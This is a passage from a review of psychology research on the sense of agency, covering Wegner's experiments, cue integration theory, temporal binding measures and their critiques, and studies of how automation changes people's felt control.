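A 2008 experiment by Moore and Patrick Haggard found signs of both prediction and later inference. People pressed a key that sometimes produced a tone, and the researchers measured temporal binding, here the shift in the perceived time of the press toward the tone. When a tone was likely, the shift occurred even on trials without one, so the prediction must have been enough to cause it. When a tone was less likely, the shift occurred only on trials where the tone sounded, so an event after the press changed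 when people thought they had pressed.

### Inferring that a thought caused an action

The psychologist Daniel Wegner argued that inference plays the main role in producing the feeling of being in control. In *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), Wegner and Wheatley ask the reader to imagine looking at a tree on a windless day, thinking that a certain branch will move, and then seeing it move. If this happened again, the reader would begin to feel responsible for moving it. They argue that people come to feel responsible for moving their own arms and legs in the same way. People have a thought, observe a movement that fits it, and infer that the thought caused the movement.

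According to this account, the inference depends on three conditions:

- Priority: the thought comes shortly before the action. Wegner and Wheatley estimate that it can come at most 3 to 30 seconds earlier, depending on whether it must stay at the centre of attention or only in short-term memory.
- Consistency: the thought fits the action. When people hold a pendulum on a chain, they can't easily tell how their hand is making it swing, so it seems to move by itself.
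- Exclusivity: the person sees no other likely cause.

Wegner and Valerie Fuller tested exclusivity by asking students to sense the tiny muscle movements of a partner, whose fingers rested on theirs, and to press "yes" or "no" keys on the partner's behalf. The students heard easy questions and thought the partner heard them too, but the partner heard nothing. The students still answered 87 per cent of the questions correctly, which must have been their own doing, yet they gave the partner 37 per cent of the credit for the answers.

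Wegner and Wheatley also make the bolder claim that unconscious processes cause both the thought and the action, so the experience of willing an action is an illusion. This doesn't follow from the three conditions. Wegner bases his account on David Hume's view of how people perceive causes in general (Nahmias, 2005). Someone watching billiards infers that one ball set another moving. A hidden magnet could fool her, but she is usually right. People may likewise infer that their thoughts cause their actions and usually be right.

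### The I Spy study

To test the effect of priority, Wegner and Wheatley paired each of 51 students with an assistant who pretended to be another participant. The two sat facing each other with their fingertips on a small board fixed to a computer mouse. Together they moved a cursor over a picture of about 50 small objects from the children's book *I Spy*. About every 30 seconds, the student heard music through headphones as a cue to stop, then rated the stop from 0 ("I allowed the stop to happen") to 100 ("I intended to make the stop").

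The student also heard words, supposedly as a distraction. On four trials, the assistant had secret instructions to force the cursor to stop on an object, such as a swan. The student heard the object's name 30 seconds, 5 seconds, or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it. On the other trials, the assistant let the student decide where to stop.

Students rated the forced stops at 52 on average, barely lower than the 56 they gave to the stops they had made freely. They rated forced stops higher when they had heard the word 1 or 5 seconds before the stop than when they had heard it 30 seconds before or 1 second after. Wegner and Wheatley also checked whether the words drew students towards the objects. On free trials, the cursor stopped an average of 7.60 centimetres from an object the student had just heard named, and 7.83 centimetres away when the word named something that wasn't in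 the picture, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The study is famous, but its evidence is fairly weak. The assistant often couldn't force the stop as planned, so only 27 to 40 of the 51 students gave a usable rating at each timing, and only eight gave one at all four timings. The effect of timing was only just statistically significant.

The ratings are also hard to interpret. Students gave their own free stops only 56 out of 100, so a rating of 52 does not suggest they were confident they had made the stop alone. They were moving the board with someone else and may have been rating their part in a shared action. Many said afterwards that they had looked for the objects they heard named, so a student who was looking for the swan when the cursor stopped there may have intended to stop on it, even though the assistant made the stop.

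### Another person's arms

The "helping hands" experiment removes some of this ambiguity, because the participants didn't contribute to the movements they saw. *Vicarious Agency* (Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman, 2004) reports three versions. Participants watched in a mirror while a helper behind them reached through the sleeves of their smock and followed recorded instructions, such as to wave with the right hand.

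In the first version, 16 participants heard the same instructions as the helper and 17 heard nothing. They then rated, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"), how much control they had felt and how much they had felt they were willing the arms to move. The average was 3.00 for those who heard the instructions and 2.05 for the others. A rating of 3 out of 7 is a modest degree of agency, though Synofzik and colleagues describe the result as a high one.

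The second version, with 137 people, added a group who heard instructions that didn't match the movements. Their feeling of control averaged 1.77, about the same as the 1.74 of people who heard nothing, while people who heard matching instructions averaged 2.46. Instructions therefore raised the feeling of control only when they matched the movements.

Participants might have guessed what the researchers wanted to hear, so this version also measured how much their skin sweated when the helper snapped a rubber band against one wrist. All three groups reacted similarly before the arm movements. Afterwards, only the people who had heard matching instructions reacted as strongly as before. But this reaction barely correlated with how much control a person reported, so it may reflect something other than agency, such as sympathy with the helper.

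The third version varied the timing of the instructions and what 123 participants did with their own hidden hands:

| What participants heard and did | Average rating, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| No instructions | 1.82 |
| Instructions 3 seconds after the helper heard them | 1.71 |
| Instructions at the same time as the helper | 2.02 |
| Instructions 3 seconds before the helper heard them | 2.55 |
| Same time, while making small matching movements | 2.87 |
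| Same time, while tapping their legs | 2.32 |

Late instructions had no benefit, as the priority condition implies. Small matching movements gave the highest rating, which suggests that signals from the participants' own muscles matter too. But in the original comparison, people who simply heard the instructions along with the helper averaged only 0.2 points more than those who heard none. Most of the advantage of hearing instructions in time came from the other groups.

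Other laboratories have since reproduced the basic effect. *Ageing and agency* (Cioffi, Cocchini and colleagues, 2017) describes two small experiments in which each person experienced both matching and mismatched instructions. In the first experiment, younger adults rated their control at 3.36 when the instructions matched and 1.39 when they didn't. In the second, their ratings were 3.22 and 1.25. The effect was weaker among older adults, whose ratings were 1.71 and 1.04 in the first experiment and 1.76 and 1.03 in the second. These differences may be larger than Wegner's partly because people who experience both conditions can compare them.

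In a study of 48 people, Van der Weiden and colleagues found that their index of felt control averaged 3.71 with matching instructions and 2.35 with mismatched ones. This difference probably overstates the effect on felt control, because the index included a question about how well people could predict the movements, and matching instructions would directly raise those ratings. Van der Weiden and colleagues also list many conceptual replications, which test the same idea with different tasks. In one, described by Wegner and colleagues, people tried to stop a moving square on a screen, but the computer might have stopped it instead. They felt more responsible when the researchers had primed them with the position where it stopped.

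### Weighing the cues

Neither account seems sufficient on its own. Wegner's doesn't easily explain why a predicted touch feels weaker, as *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism* (2026) points out, and the comparator model has trouble with people's sense of agency over arms they aren't moving. Moore, Tang and Cioffi (2020), in *Schizotypy and the vicarious experience of agency*, report a growing consensus that internal motor signals and external information about the situation both contribute to the sense of agency.

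Moore and his colleagues developed this idea into the cue integration theory. They suggest that the brain relies more on whichever cue is more reliable. The theory is usually stated in words, but a standard formula for combining uncertain measurements makes it precise. Each cue i receives the weight

w_i = (1/variance_i) / sum of (1/variance_j)

where the sum covers all the cues. The variance measures how much a cue would fluctuate if the same situation occurred again, so a steadier cue receives more weight.

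Suppose that 0 means "I had nothing to do with it" and 1 means "I did it entirely". A person moves a cursor, and her internal cue, the match between prediction and feedback, says 0.9 with a variance of 0.01. An external cue, perhaps the knowledge that someone else is also holding a mouse, says 0.3 with a variance of 0.04. Dividing 1 by each variance gives 100 and 25, so the weights are 100/125 = 0.8 and 25/125 = 0.2. The combined value is

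0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

Now a machine comes between her hand and the cursor and responds a little differently each time. Her internal cue still says 0.9 on average, but its variance rises to 0.16. Dividing 1 by 0.16 gives 6.25, so the weights become 6.25/31.25 = 0.2 for the internal cue and 25/31.25 = 0.8 for the external one. The combined value falls to

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42

Her sense of agency has fallen by almost half, even though the average value of each cue is the same, because she now relies mostly on the cue that points to someone else.

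These numbers are illustrative. The formula also assumes that the errors in the cues are independent and that the cues concern the same thing. These assumptions may not hold when the cues disagree sharply. For example, someone who sees the cursor follow her movements exactly while another person seems to be steering it might conclude that the other mouse is unplugged, rather than that she did 78 per cent of the work.

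Some evidence fits the theory. In Moore and Haggard's experiment, the tone itself mattered more when it was harder to predict. Moore describes another study in which people pointed with their hand hidden under a screen, while a white disc on the screen showed a rotated version of the movement. People with schizophrenia, whose internal predictions tend to be less reliable, based their judgements of agency more on what they saw.

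The theory could also explain why the arms illusion was weaker in older adults. Cioffi and colleagues found that the older group was better at counting their heartbeats and at matching the position of one hand with the other with their eyes closed. They suggest that older people rely more on internal cues. But neither test measured how well people predict the results of their movements. Unless researchers measure the reliability of the relevant cues beforehand, they can explain almost any result by assuming that one cue was more reliable.

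### A feeling, then a judgement

Cue integration, as described so far, produces a single value. In 2008, Synofzik and colleagues proposed an account with two steps, which correspond to the feeling and the judgement of agency.

First, the motor system checks whether feedback fits the movement, which produces the feeling of being in control. The person then combines that feeling with what they already know to judge who or what caused the event.

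People can lack the feeling of agency over an action and still judge correctly that they did it. For example, someone means to type an "s" and sees a "d" appear. For an instant, she doesn't feel that she typed it. Then she remembers that nobody else is using the keyboard and concludes that her finger must have slipped.

This account could include cue integration, since the brain might weigh different cues at each step. The feeling of control and the judgement of control would then have separate values, whereas the worked example had only one. A machine could reduce the feeling without changing the judgement, or the other way round.

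### When a machine stands in between

Suppose software helps a person with shaky hands by pulling the cursor towards the button she is aiming at. According to the comparator model, she should feel less in control at first, even though she hits more buttons, because the cursor departs from the path she predicted. If the software always pulls in the same way, she can learn to predict the path, and the feeling of control should return. If it pulls unpredictably, her predictions will continue to be wrong. This reasoning assumes that her brain compares the cursor's whole path with the predicted one. If it mainly compares where the cursor ends up, accurate help could strengthen her feeling of control from the start.

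Wegner's account gives more weight than the comparator model to whether a computer user knows that software is helping to move her cursor. If she doesn't notice the help, she should take all the credit, because the cursor goes where she meant it to go. Telling her about the software gives her another possible cause for the movement, which should weaken her sense of agency even if the cursor moves exactly as before. The comparator model predicts no such drop unless the information changes what she expects the cursor to do. Researchers could test these predictions by keeping the software's pull on the cursor the same and telling only some people about it.

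Both accounts have more difficulty explaining the feeling of control when a person acts through an AI agent. When the traveller asks for a hotel, her motor system can predict how the keys will feel, but it can't predict a booking twenty minutes later. The comparator model therefore explains almost nothing about her sense of agency over the booking. *Me and we* (van der Wel, 2015) identifies similar problems when two people act together, since neither has access to the other's motor signals and neither is meant to be the only cause of the outcome.

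Wegner's account implies that the traveller will feel little agency over the booking, because her thought came long before it and the agent is an obvious alternative cause. If the agent announced each step a few seconds before taking it, her sense of agency should strengthen, because the announcements, like the instructions in the headphones, would give her a matching thought at the right moment. The same messages sent after each step should not have this effect. In either case, she gains no actual control unless she can stop or change a step.

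Cue integration predicts that she will depend heavily on external cues, which can raise or lower her feeling of control. Suppose her internal cue is 0.3 and as unreliable as in the machine example, while an email that begins "You have booked" gives her an external cue of 0.9. With weights of 0.2 for the internal cue and 0.8 for the external one, the combined value is 0.78, as high as when she was moving the cursor herself. An email that begins "Your agent has booked" could lower it.

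According to the two-step account, the result will also depend on what researchers measure. The traveller may have no immediate feeling of having booked the room but still say that she booked it, because nobody else asked for a room.

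## How the sense of agency is measured, and what the measures show

Researchers have to measure the feeling of agency and the judgement of agency separately to find out whether the traveller can judge that she booked a room without feeling that she did. They measure the judgement by asking people and the feeling mostly by using temporal binding, though they disagree about whether temporal binding actually measures that feeling.

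### Asking people

Explicit ratings are the simplest measure of agency. Wegner asked people to rate how much control they felt over another person's arms, and other researchers ask participants whether they were responsible for a sound or an on-screen movement. The answers measure the judgement of agency directly, unless people lie or misunderstand the question.

Ratings are a poorer guide to the feeling of agency. *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* points out that people may give the answer they think the researcher wants, and that asking may change the experience. Someone absorbed in typing doesn't wonder whether she is the one doing it until a researcher asks her. Hoerl, Lorimer and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Binding, Causation, and Agency*, review the arguments for looking for another measure, including that people may shade their answers to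 make a good impression and that the feeling is too faint for them to describe accurately even if they try.

The question can also be ambiguous. Asked how much control she had, the traveller could answer about her typing or about the booking. Grünbaum and Christensen (2020), in *Measures of agency*, call the first bodily agency and the second external agency. They also distinguish the ability to tell who did something from the feeling of doing it. A study of the "sense of agency" might therefore be about any of four things, and Grünbaum and Christensen complain that researchers seldom specify which.

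### The clock method

People in a binding experiment report only when things happened, not whether they feel in control. Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002) introduced the method in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*. Their nine participants watched a clock hand that went round once every 2.56 seconds.

In one block of 40 trials, participants pressed a key whenever they liked and reported where the clock hand had been when they pressed it. In another block, they only heard a tone and reported where the clock hand had been at that moment. These two blocks served as baselines, because people misjudge the time of an event even when nothing else happens. In two further blocks, each key press produced a tone 250 milliseconds later. Participants reported the time of the press in one and the time of the tone in the other.

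Haggard and colleagues also needed a movement that people made without intending to. They made the hand twitch with a magnetic pulse over the part of the brain that controls movement, and again played a tone 250 milliseconds later.

The table shows the average errors in milliseconds. A positive number means that people placed the event later than it happened.

| Event that people timed | Error when it occurred alone | Error when the movement and tone both occurred | Shift |
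|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary key press | +6 | +21 | +15 |
| Tone after the key press | +15 | −31 | −46 |
| Involuntary twitch | +83 | +56 | −27 |
| Tone after the twitch | +15 | +46 | +31 |

When a press produced a tone, people judged the press to be 15 milliseconds later, and the tone 46 milliseconds earlier, than they otherwise would. Researchers call the first shift action binding and the second outcome binding. Together, the shifts made the two events seem 61 milliseconds closer in time.

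To find the perceived interval, take the press as happening at 0 and the tone at 250. People placed the press at 21 and the tone at 250 − 31 = 219, so they perceived an interval of

219 − 21 = 198 milliseconds

Their baseline errors alone would have put the press at 6 and the tone at 265, which are 259 milliseconds apart, again 61 more than 198. Subtracting the 61 from the real 250 instead gives 189, the interval that someone with no baseline errors would have perceived.

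After the involuntary twitch, the shifts went the other way and moved the events 27 + 31 = 58 milliseconds farther apart. People still perceived the interval nearly correctly, placing the twitch at 56 milliseconds and the tone at 296, an interval of 240 milliseconds. The shifts count as a separation only because people had placed the twitch so late when it occurred alone.

These effects are small. The clock hand took about 43 milliseconds to move from one minute mark to the next, so 61 milliseconds is about one and a half marks. Individual readings varied by roughly that much from trial to trial, so binding shows up only in averages.

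Attention can distort this kind of report because an event tends to seem earlier when people attend to it. Haggard and colleagues replied that a general change like this would shift both reported times in the same direction, but the reported times of the press and the tone moved towards each other.

In a second experiment, twelve students pressed a key and heard a tone after 250, 450 or 650 milliseconds. When the delay stayed the same throughout a block, the perceived time of the tone shifted towards the press by 97, 35 and 11 milliseconds respectively. When the delays were mixed, it shifted by only 32 milliseconds at the shortest delay, and shifted slightly away from the press at the longer ones. So binding was strongest when the tone came soon after the press and at a predictable time.

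### Judging the interval directly

Many researchers now leave out the clock and ask people how long the gap was between an action and its result. People type an estimate in milliseconds or reproduce the gap by pressing a key twice. The researchers compare these estimates with estimates of the gap between two events that the person only observed, such as two tones.

*Intentional Binding* (Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues, 2023) describes one explanation for why an action might make the gap before its effect seem shorter. The brain may judge time by counting pulses from an internal pacemaker, which slows down between a cause and its effect. For example, if the pacemaker normally emits a pulse every 10 milliseconds, a 250-millisecond gap contains 25 pulses. If the pacemaker slows to one pulse every 12 milliseconds, the gap contains about 21 and seems to last about 210 milliseconds.

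### The evidence that intention matters

The best support for binding as a measure of agency comes from *Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (*Psychological Bulletin*, 2025), a meta-analysis of 75 published studies that used the clock method. Action binding was modest and outcome binding was large. Both were stronger for more voluntary actions, as expected if binding reflects a feeling of having acted.

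Outcome binding also depended on whether people saw, heard or felt the result, whether it was pleasant, and how long it took to arrive. This makes outcome binding harder to interpret. If people show less of it with one machine than with another, the first machine may make them feel less in control, or it may just respond more slowly.

The meta-analysis shows that, on average, binding differs between voluntary and less voluntary actions. But the conditions in such studies usually differ in other ways too, and pooling 75 studies doesn't correct this flaw if many of them share it.

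Gutzeit and colleagues point out two such flaws. In interval studies, people usually move in one condition and only watch or listen in the other, and moving can itself distort how people perceive time. Studies that compare voluntary movements with involuntary ones avoid this problem, but the voluntary movements are often more predictable, since people know when they are about to press a key but not when a magnetic pulse will make their hand twitch. Predictability also affects how long things seem to last. In an experiment they cite, Kirsch and colleagues made the two kinds of movement equally predictable, and the difference in binding disappeared.

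### Binding without an intention

In 2012, Marc Buehner found binding when a machine pressed the button and the participant only watched. Intention could still play a role, since binding might be stronger when people act for themselves. Suzuki, Lush and colleagues tested that possibility in virtual reality in *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (2019).

Suzuki and colleagues had participants press a virtual button, watch a virtual hand press it, or see it go down by itself. The hand replayed the participant's own earlier movements, so it looked the same as a real press. Participants judged the gap before the following tone to be equally short whether they or the hand pressed the button, and longer when the button moved by itself. In a follow-up experiment, however, participants reported more agency when they pressed the button themselves. The researchers concluded that binding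 comes from perceiving one event as the cause of another and need not involve intention.

Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, ran three versions of this experiment with 26 people in each. The real gaps were 200, 400 and 800 milliseconds, or 467 on average. People judged them as follows, in milliseconds:

| Version | Pressed the button | Watched a hand press it | Saw it move by itself |
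|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps of the same length grouped together | 271 | 335 | 308 |
| Gaps in random order | 315 | 351 | 346 |
| Random order, replaying the participant's own movements | 378 | 410 | 411 |

In every version, the gap seemed shortest when people pressed the button themselves. The third version followed the original procedure closely, so this seriously challenges Suzuki and colleagues' result.

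The reason the two studies disagree is less clear. Wiesing and Zimmermann had suspected that people in the original study drew their estimates towards the average gap, which would have hidden a difference between the conditions. They grouped gaps of the same length together to reduce this tendency, but it was about equally strong in both versions. They now suggest that the original equipment may have tracked hand movements less accurately.

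Wiesing and Zimmermann conclude that binding depends on intention. But unlike those who watched, the people who pressed the button also moved their arms, so the movement alone could have shortened the perceived gap.

Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024) separated the effects of movement and intention in *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding*. Their participants judged the time between one of three events and a later sight or sound. The events were about equally predictable: a voluntary movement, a passive movement of the participant's body, or an event outside it. Participants judged the gap to be shorter after a movement than after an outside event, but no shorter after a voluntary movement than after a passive one. If this is right, people in the experiments by Wiesing and Zimmermann may have judged the gap to be shorter because they moved, whether or not they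 intended to.

A recent study conflicts with Kong and colleagues' findings. In *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, Mariano, Stanco and colleagues (2026) had 70 adults switch on a virtual light bulb with an active or a passive hand movement. When the virtual hands stayed still, active movements produced no more binding than passive ones. When the virtual hands moved with the real ones, active movements produced more binding, but only when the light came on after 200 milliseconds, not after 400 or 600. Intention therefore had an effect in only one of six comparisons, so the effect is fragile at best.

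### Keeping the action and removing the agency

Gutzeit and colleagues instead kept the voluntary action in both conditions and changed only whether people thought it had an effect.

They first checked that their task could produce ordinary binding. Forty people pressed a key that turned an on-screen symbol yellow after a delay of 300, 500 or 700 milliseconds, then reproduced the delay. In the comparison condition, a symbol appeared and changed colour without a key press. People reproduced shorter delays when they had pressed the key, as in earlier studies.

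In the second experiment, people pressed a key in both conditions. But in the new comparison condition, the symbol had already been changing colour at random before the key press. It changed one last time afterwards, and people had good reason to think it would have done so anyway. They said they felt responsible for the change in the first condition but not in the comparison condition. The delays they reproduced did not differ between the two conditions.

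A defender of the measure could answer that the ratings captured people's judgement, while binding captured their feeling. The last colour change came just after each press, so it may have felt like their own doing even though they knew it wasn't. But this defence needs other evidence that the feeling was there. If researchers accept binding as evidence of agency when it agrees with ratings, and as evidence of a separate feeling when it doesn't, no result could count against the measure.

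### One mechanism or two

Hoerl and colleagues propose two possible explanations for these findings. The first is that binding has two sources, a belief that one event caused another and a feeling of agency. Voluntary actions would involve both, so they would usually produce more binding than events people merely watch.

The second explanation, which Hoerl and colleagues develop, needs only the belief about causes. People expect causes and effects to be close together in time, so events that seem causally linked also seem closer. Acting for oneself can strengthen the belief that two events are linked. Someone who only watches a lamp light up just after a button goes down might suspect a coincidence, or a hidden timer that controls both. A person who presses the button at moments of her own choosing, and sees the lamp light up each time, has better reason to think that the button works. She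 should therefore show more binding, even if binding has nothing to do with how the press feels.

On this account, voluntary actions can produce more binding, as the meta-analysis found, even if researchers are wrong to treat binding as a measure of the feeling of agency. The separation between the involuntary twitch and the tone also fits this account. According to *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception*, that separation would be expected if people did not take the twitch to be the tone's cause.

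The causal account also better explains binding over long delays. Dewey and Knoblich (2014) note in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?* that some studies have found binding with delays of more than a second, well beyond the range in which the brain's motor predictions are thought to work. A belief that the button controls the lamp isn't limited to that range. Neither account is established, and a single experiment that finds more binding for voluntary actions can't show which is right, because both predict that result.

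### Different methods, different answers

Whatever binding reflects, the way researchers measure it affects the results. Haggard and colleagues found less binding as the delay grew when they used the clock, but Humphreys and Buehner found more when people directly estimated intervals of up to two seconds. Wiesing and Zimmermann cite a 2022 study by Siebertz and Jansen in which people's binding on the clock task was unrelated to their binding on the interval task.

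Silver, Tatler and colleagues (2026), in *Method matters*, compared two versions of the interval task online. They recruited 210 people. Half pressed a key and saw a button on the screen go down after a delay, while the other half watched a drawing of a hand press a button, which then changed colour. Some people in each half typed an estimate of the delay, and the others reproduced it with two key presses. The seven delays ranged from 200 to 2,600 milliseconds.

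Reproduced delays got shorter relative to the real delays as the real delays increased, while typed estimates were too long in the middle of the range and too short at both ends. The difference between acting and watching also depended on the method at five of the seven delays. It appeared at delays between 1,000 and 1,800 milliseconds with typed estimates, but only at 200 milliseconds with reproduction.

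Where differences did appear, people who had acted judged the delays to be longer than people who had watched, the opposite of what was expected. Silver and colleagues attribute this to the design of their experiment. The button on the screen went down instantly, so people who watched knew exactly when the delay began. Those who pressed a key may have started counting earlier, when they decided to press it or began to move a finger.

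They also excluded participants who gave very short answers or whose answers bore little relation to the real delays, which left 136 of the original 210. They excluded 42 per cent of the people who acted and 29 per cent of those who watched, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than whether they acted or watched.

Because of these problems, the study is weak evidence about whether acting shortens perceived time. It is better evidence about the methods, which gave different results with the same displays and delays. In a second online experiment, which told some people that another participant had produced the result, the findings also differed by method. Other researchers have found binding online, often with the clock, so online testing isn't the whole problem. But an online study that uses one interval method at one or two delays could find or miss an effect because of the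 method or delays used.

### Binding and ratings rarely go together

If binding and ratings both measure the sense of agency, people who show more binding should tend to report more agency. Grünbaum and Christensen describe several studies that looked for this link and did not find it, though at least one other study reported it.

Binding doesn't clearly agree with other indirect measures either, such as sensory attenuation, the weakening of sensations that people produce themselves. Both are supposed to depend on predicting the results of one's movements, but Dewey and Knoblich found no significant relation between them.

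*Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* (2024) compared binding with scores on a questionnaire about agency in people with and without depression. Binding accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in scores, an amount that could easily be due to chance. This is a weak test, because the questionnaire covers people's general sense of agency and the binding task involved only one kind of key press.

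Mariano and colleagues compared the measures more closely by asking for a rating and a time estimate on every trial. People gave higher ratings after active movements in both experiments, including the one without binding. In the experiment with moving virtual hands, Mariano and colleagues tested whether binding correlated with ratings in six combinations of movement and delay. They found a correlation only for active movements at 200 milliseconds, where it was fairly strong (0.48). Binding also appeared only in that condition, so the link may be real but limited to conditions with some binding to measure. The correlation came from an exploratory analysis of 31 people and needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

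The two measures may move in opposite directions. *Intentional binding decreases during learning* (2025) reports that binding weakens as people learn a task, although people who perform better generally report more agency.

There are innocent explanations for a missing correlation. On the two-step account, measures of feeling and judgement need not agree closely. Noise also hides real links. If each measure has a reliability between 0 and 1, which is how well it agrees with itself when repeated, then

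observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

If the true correlation were 0.6 and each measure had a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation would be about 0.3, which would not be statistically significant in a study of 31 people.

This defends the theory that feeling and judgement are related, but it does little to show that binding is a useful measure. A researcher can't use such a noisy measure to find out how one person feels about one machine. *Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency* (2026) calls such measures a proxy for the experience of agency, and reports that researchers still disagree about whether they concern the same experience as explicit ratings.

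### How to read a binding result

Suppose researchers test two versions of software that steadies a shaky hand. A sound confirms each click, and people show more binding between click and sound with version A. Before concluding anything about agency, the researchers should check that the sound comes equally quickly and predictably in both versions, that people make the same movements, and that the method was the same. If these all match, people probably connected their click with the sound more closely in version A. They may have felt more in control, or just been more confident that the click caused the sound.

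Binding concerns only when events seem to happen, so the result would not show that version A gives people more actual control or that they would claim more credit for what they clicked on. If people also rated their control higher with version A, there would be better evidence that it strengthens the sense of agency, because it is hard to see how the same bias could affect both a rating and a time estimate. The same checks apply to the study by Berberian and colleagues, which used binding to investigate agency with an autopilot.

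Binding is of little use for studying the traveller's booking. Researchers could measure it between her last key press and the beep that confirms her message, but this would only tell them about sending the message. The booking happens twenty minutes later, far outside the few seconds these experiments cover. To learn whether she feels that she booked the room, they would have to ask her, and make clear that they mean the booking, not the typing.

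## What happens to the sense of agency when a machine does part of the task

An autopilot can take over a flying task one step at a time, so researchers can test how much each step contributes to a person's sense of agency. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues ran such a test in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012) with 13 people from a French aerospace laboratory who had no particular expertise in flying.

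### An aircraft task at four levels of automation

Participants watched a simulated aircraft follow its route until another aircraft appeared in the way. To avoid a collision, the participant or the machine had to choose a new heading, set it on the autopilot and engage it. Participants set the heading with a scroll wheel and engaged it with a button. A green light and a short sound confirmed that the heading was engaged. After another 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds, a message showed whether the manoeuvre had worked.

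The machine always detected the other aircraft. The level of automation determined who did the rest:

| Level of automation | Chose the heading | Set it | Engaged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Person | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision | Machine | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision and setting | Machine | Machine | Person |
| Full automation | Machine | Machine | Machine |

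Participants completed nine trials at each level. After every trial, they estimated the delay between the engagement and the message. At the end of each level, they rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre, on a scale from 0 to 3.

With every step the machine took over, the ratings fell and the delays seemed longer. Berberian and colleagues interpret the longer perceived delays as weaker binding.

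The first three levels are the most useful to compare because participants pressed the same button and waited through the same delays. Only the work before the press differed, yet it affected how long the delay seemed. Berberian and colleagues conclude that choosing and preparing an action contribute to the sense of agency, as does comparing expected and actual results.

Full automation is harder to compare with the other levels because nobody pressed a button and participants instead timed the delay from the green light. The missing press alone could have made the delay seem longer, since *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action* suggests that binding may need only a voluntary action that determines when an event occurs.

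The estimates are also rough, since each person judged each delay only three times per level of automation. Automation made no reliable difference at the shortest delay, 750 milliseconds, although binding studies that use a clock usually find the strongest effects at short delays. Berberian and colleagues suggest that the range of delays at which binding occurs depends on the task. A simpler possibility is that automation lengthened all the estimates by the same percentage. A 10 per cent increase would add 225 milliseconds at the longest delay but only 75 at the shortest, a difference that could easily go undetected with three estimates per person. People with less to do may also have paid more attention to time, which could lengthen their estimates without changing how much control they felt.

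The ratings have a different weakness. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019) point out in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* that people who notice that an experiment has several conditions tend to rate them differently, even if they feel equally in control in each. This may have affected the ratings in the aircraft task, where participants could easily tell how much the machine was doing.

Berberian and colleagues report an average correlation of −0.84 between each person's time estimates and ratings. But each correlation came from only four points, one per level of automation, and any two measures that change steadily with automation will correlate strongly. The result therefore doesn't show that the two measures reflect the same experience.

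### Continuous help with a joystick

In other tasks, people feel at least as much in control with help as without it. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency during continuous action*, Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021) asked people to use a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar. The bar moved unpredictably and changed width, so its centre was hard to follow. Participants were not told that the computer reduced their errors by a fixed percentage, which Ueda and colleagues call the level of automation.

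If a is this level as a fraction, the cursor's position on the screen was

shown position = (1 − a) × joystick position + a × centre of the bar

Suppose that, without automation, a participant's joystick would put the cursor 100 pixels to the right of the centre. At 33 per cent automation, the cursor appears 67 pixels from the centre, and at 90 per cent, 10 pixels. If she then moves the joystick far enough to shift the cursor 50 pixels without automation, it shifts only 5 at 90 per cent. The factor (1 − a) therefore measures her actual control over the cursor's position. At 100 per cent automation, the factor is zero, and the cursor follows the bar perfectly whatever she does.

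The cursor was invisible for the first five seconds of each trial, so that participants wouldn't see it start moving before they did. It also disappeared if they stopped moving it for more than a second. After each trial, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they had felt in control of the cursor and how well they had done.

Two experiments each tested 30 people. People felt more in control at 33 per cent automation than under full manual control. Their ratings at 66, 80, 85 and 90 per cent did not differ significantly from those under manual control, and they felt less in control at 95 and 100 per cent. They rated their own performance highest under full automation. When the computer made their errors 66 per cent larger instead, they felt less in control.

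Ueda and colleagues conclude that automation strengthened the sense of agency until the level of automation exceeded 90 per cent. Only the results at 33 per cent automation clearly support an increase, and 30 people are too few to show that the ratings at 90 per cent equalled those for manual control. But the study shows that people can lose most of their actual control without a large drop in how much control they report.

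The comparator model can explain why the feeling of control eventually faded as the help increased. With a little help, the cursor stayed close to where participants expected their joystick to put it, but with a lot, it followed the bar much better than their hands did, and the mismatch became noticeable. In a later analysis of the second experiment, people reported less control when the gap between the joystick's position and the visible cursor was larger.

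### Help with pointing

In 2012, Coyle, Moore and colleagues studied software that helped people move a mouse pointer to a target, in *I did that! Measuring Users’ Experience of Agency in their own Actions*. People clicked on the target, heard a tone and estimated the delay between the click and the tone. Limerick and colleagues report that binding persisted with mild help but weakened significantly with medium and high levels of help, even when the computer did what the person intended.

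In Ueda's task, people could lose 90 per cent of their control before their ratings of agency fell noticeably, while Coyle and colleagues found a reduced sense of agency with only medium help in a pointing task. These results can't be compared directly, because "medium" help has no equivalent on Ueda's percentage scale. The experiments also measured agency differently, Ueda's with ratings and Coyle's with binding, and the two measures often disagree.

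### Why the results differ

One possible explanation is that Ueda's participants steered throughout the tracking task while the computer adjusted the result, so they constantly saw the cursor respond to their hands. In the aircraft task, the machine took over whole steps.

Another is that help made people better at tracking. In a 2015 experiment by Wen, Yamashita and Asama, which Ueda and colleagues describe, people used two keys to move a dot into a square. They did better and felt more in control when the computer ignored any key press that would have moved the dot away from the square. Wen and colleagues add that a delay between key press and movement made the game difficult, so people may have judged their control by whether they reached the square. Berberian and colleagues report no success rates for the aircraft study, so it is unclear whether automation improved the results there.

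People may also take credit for help they don't notice, but this can't explain the difference between the studies on its own. Ueda's participants didn't know about the help, while Berberian's could see what the machine did. This would fit Wegner's idea that people feel less responsible when they see another possible cause. However, when Inoue and colleagues told people about the help in a similar game in 2017, the players' sense of agency still increased. Coyle's participants also knew, but their binding weakened.

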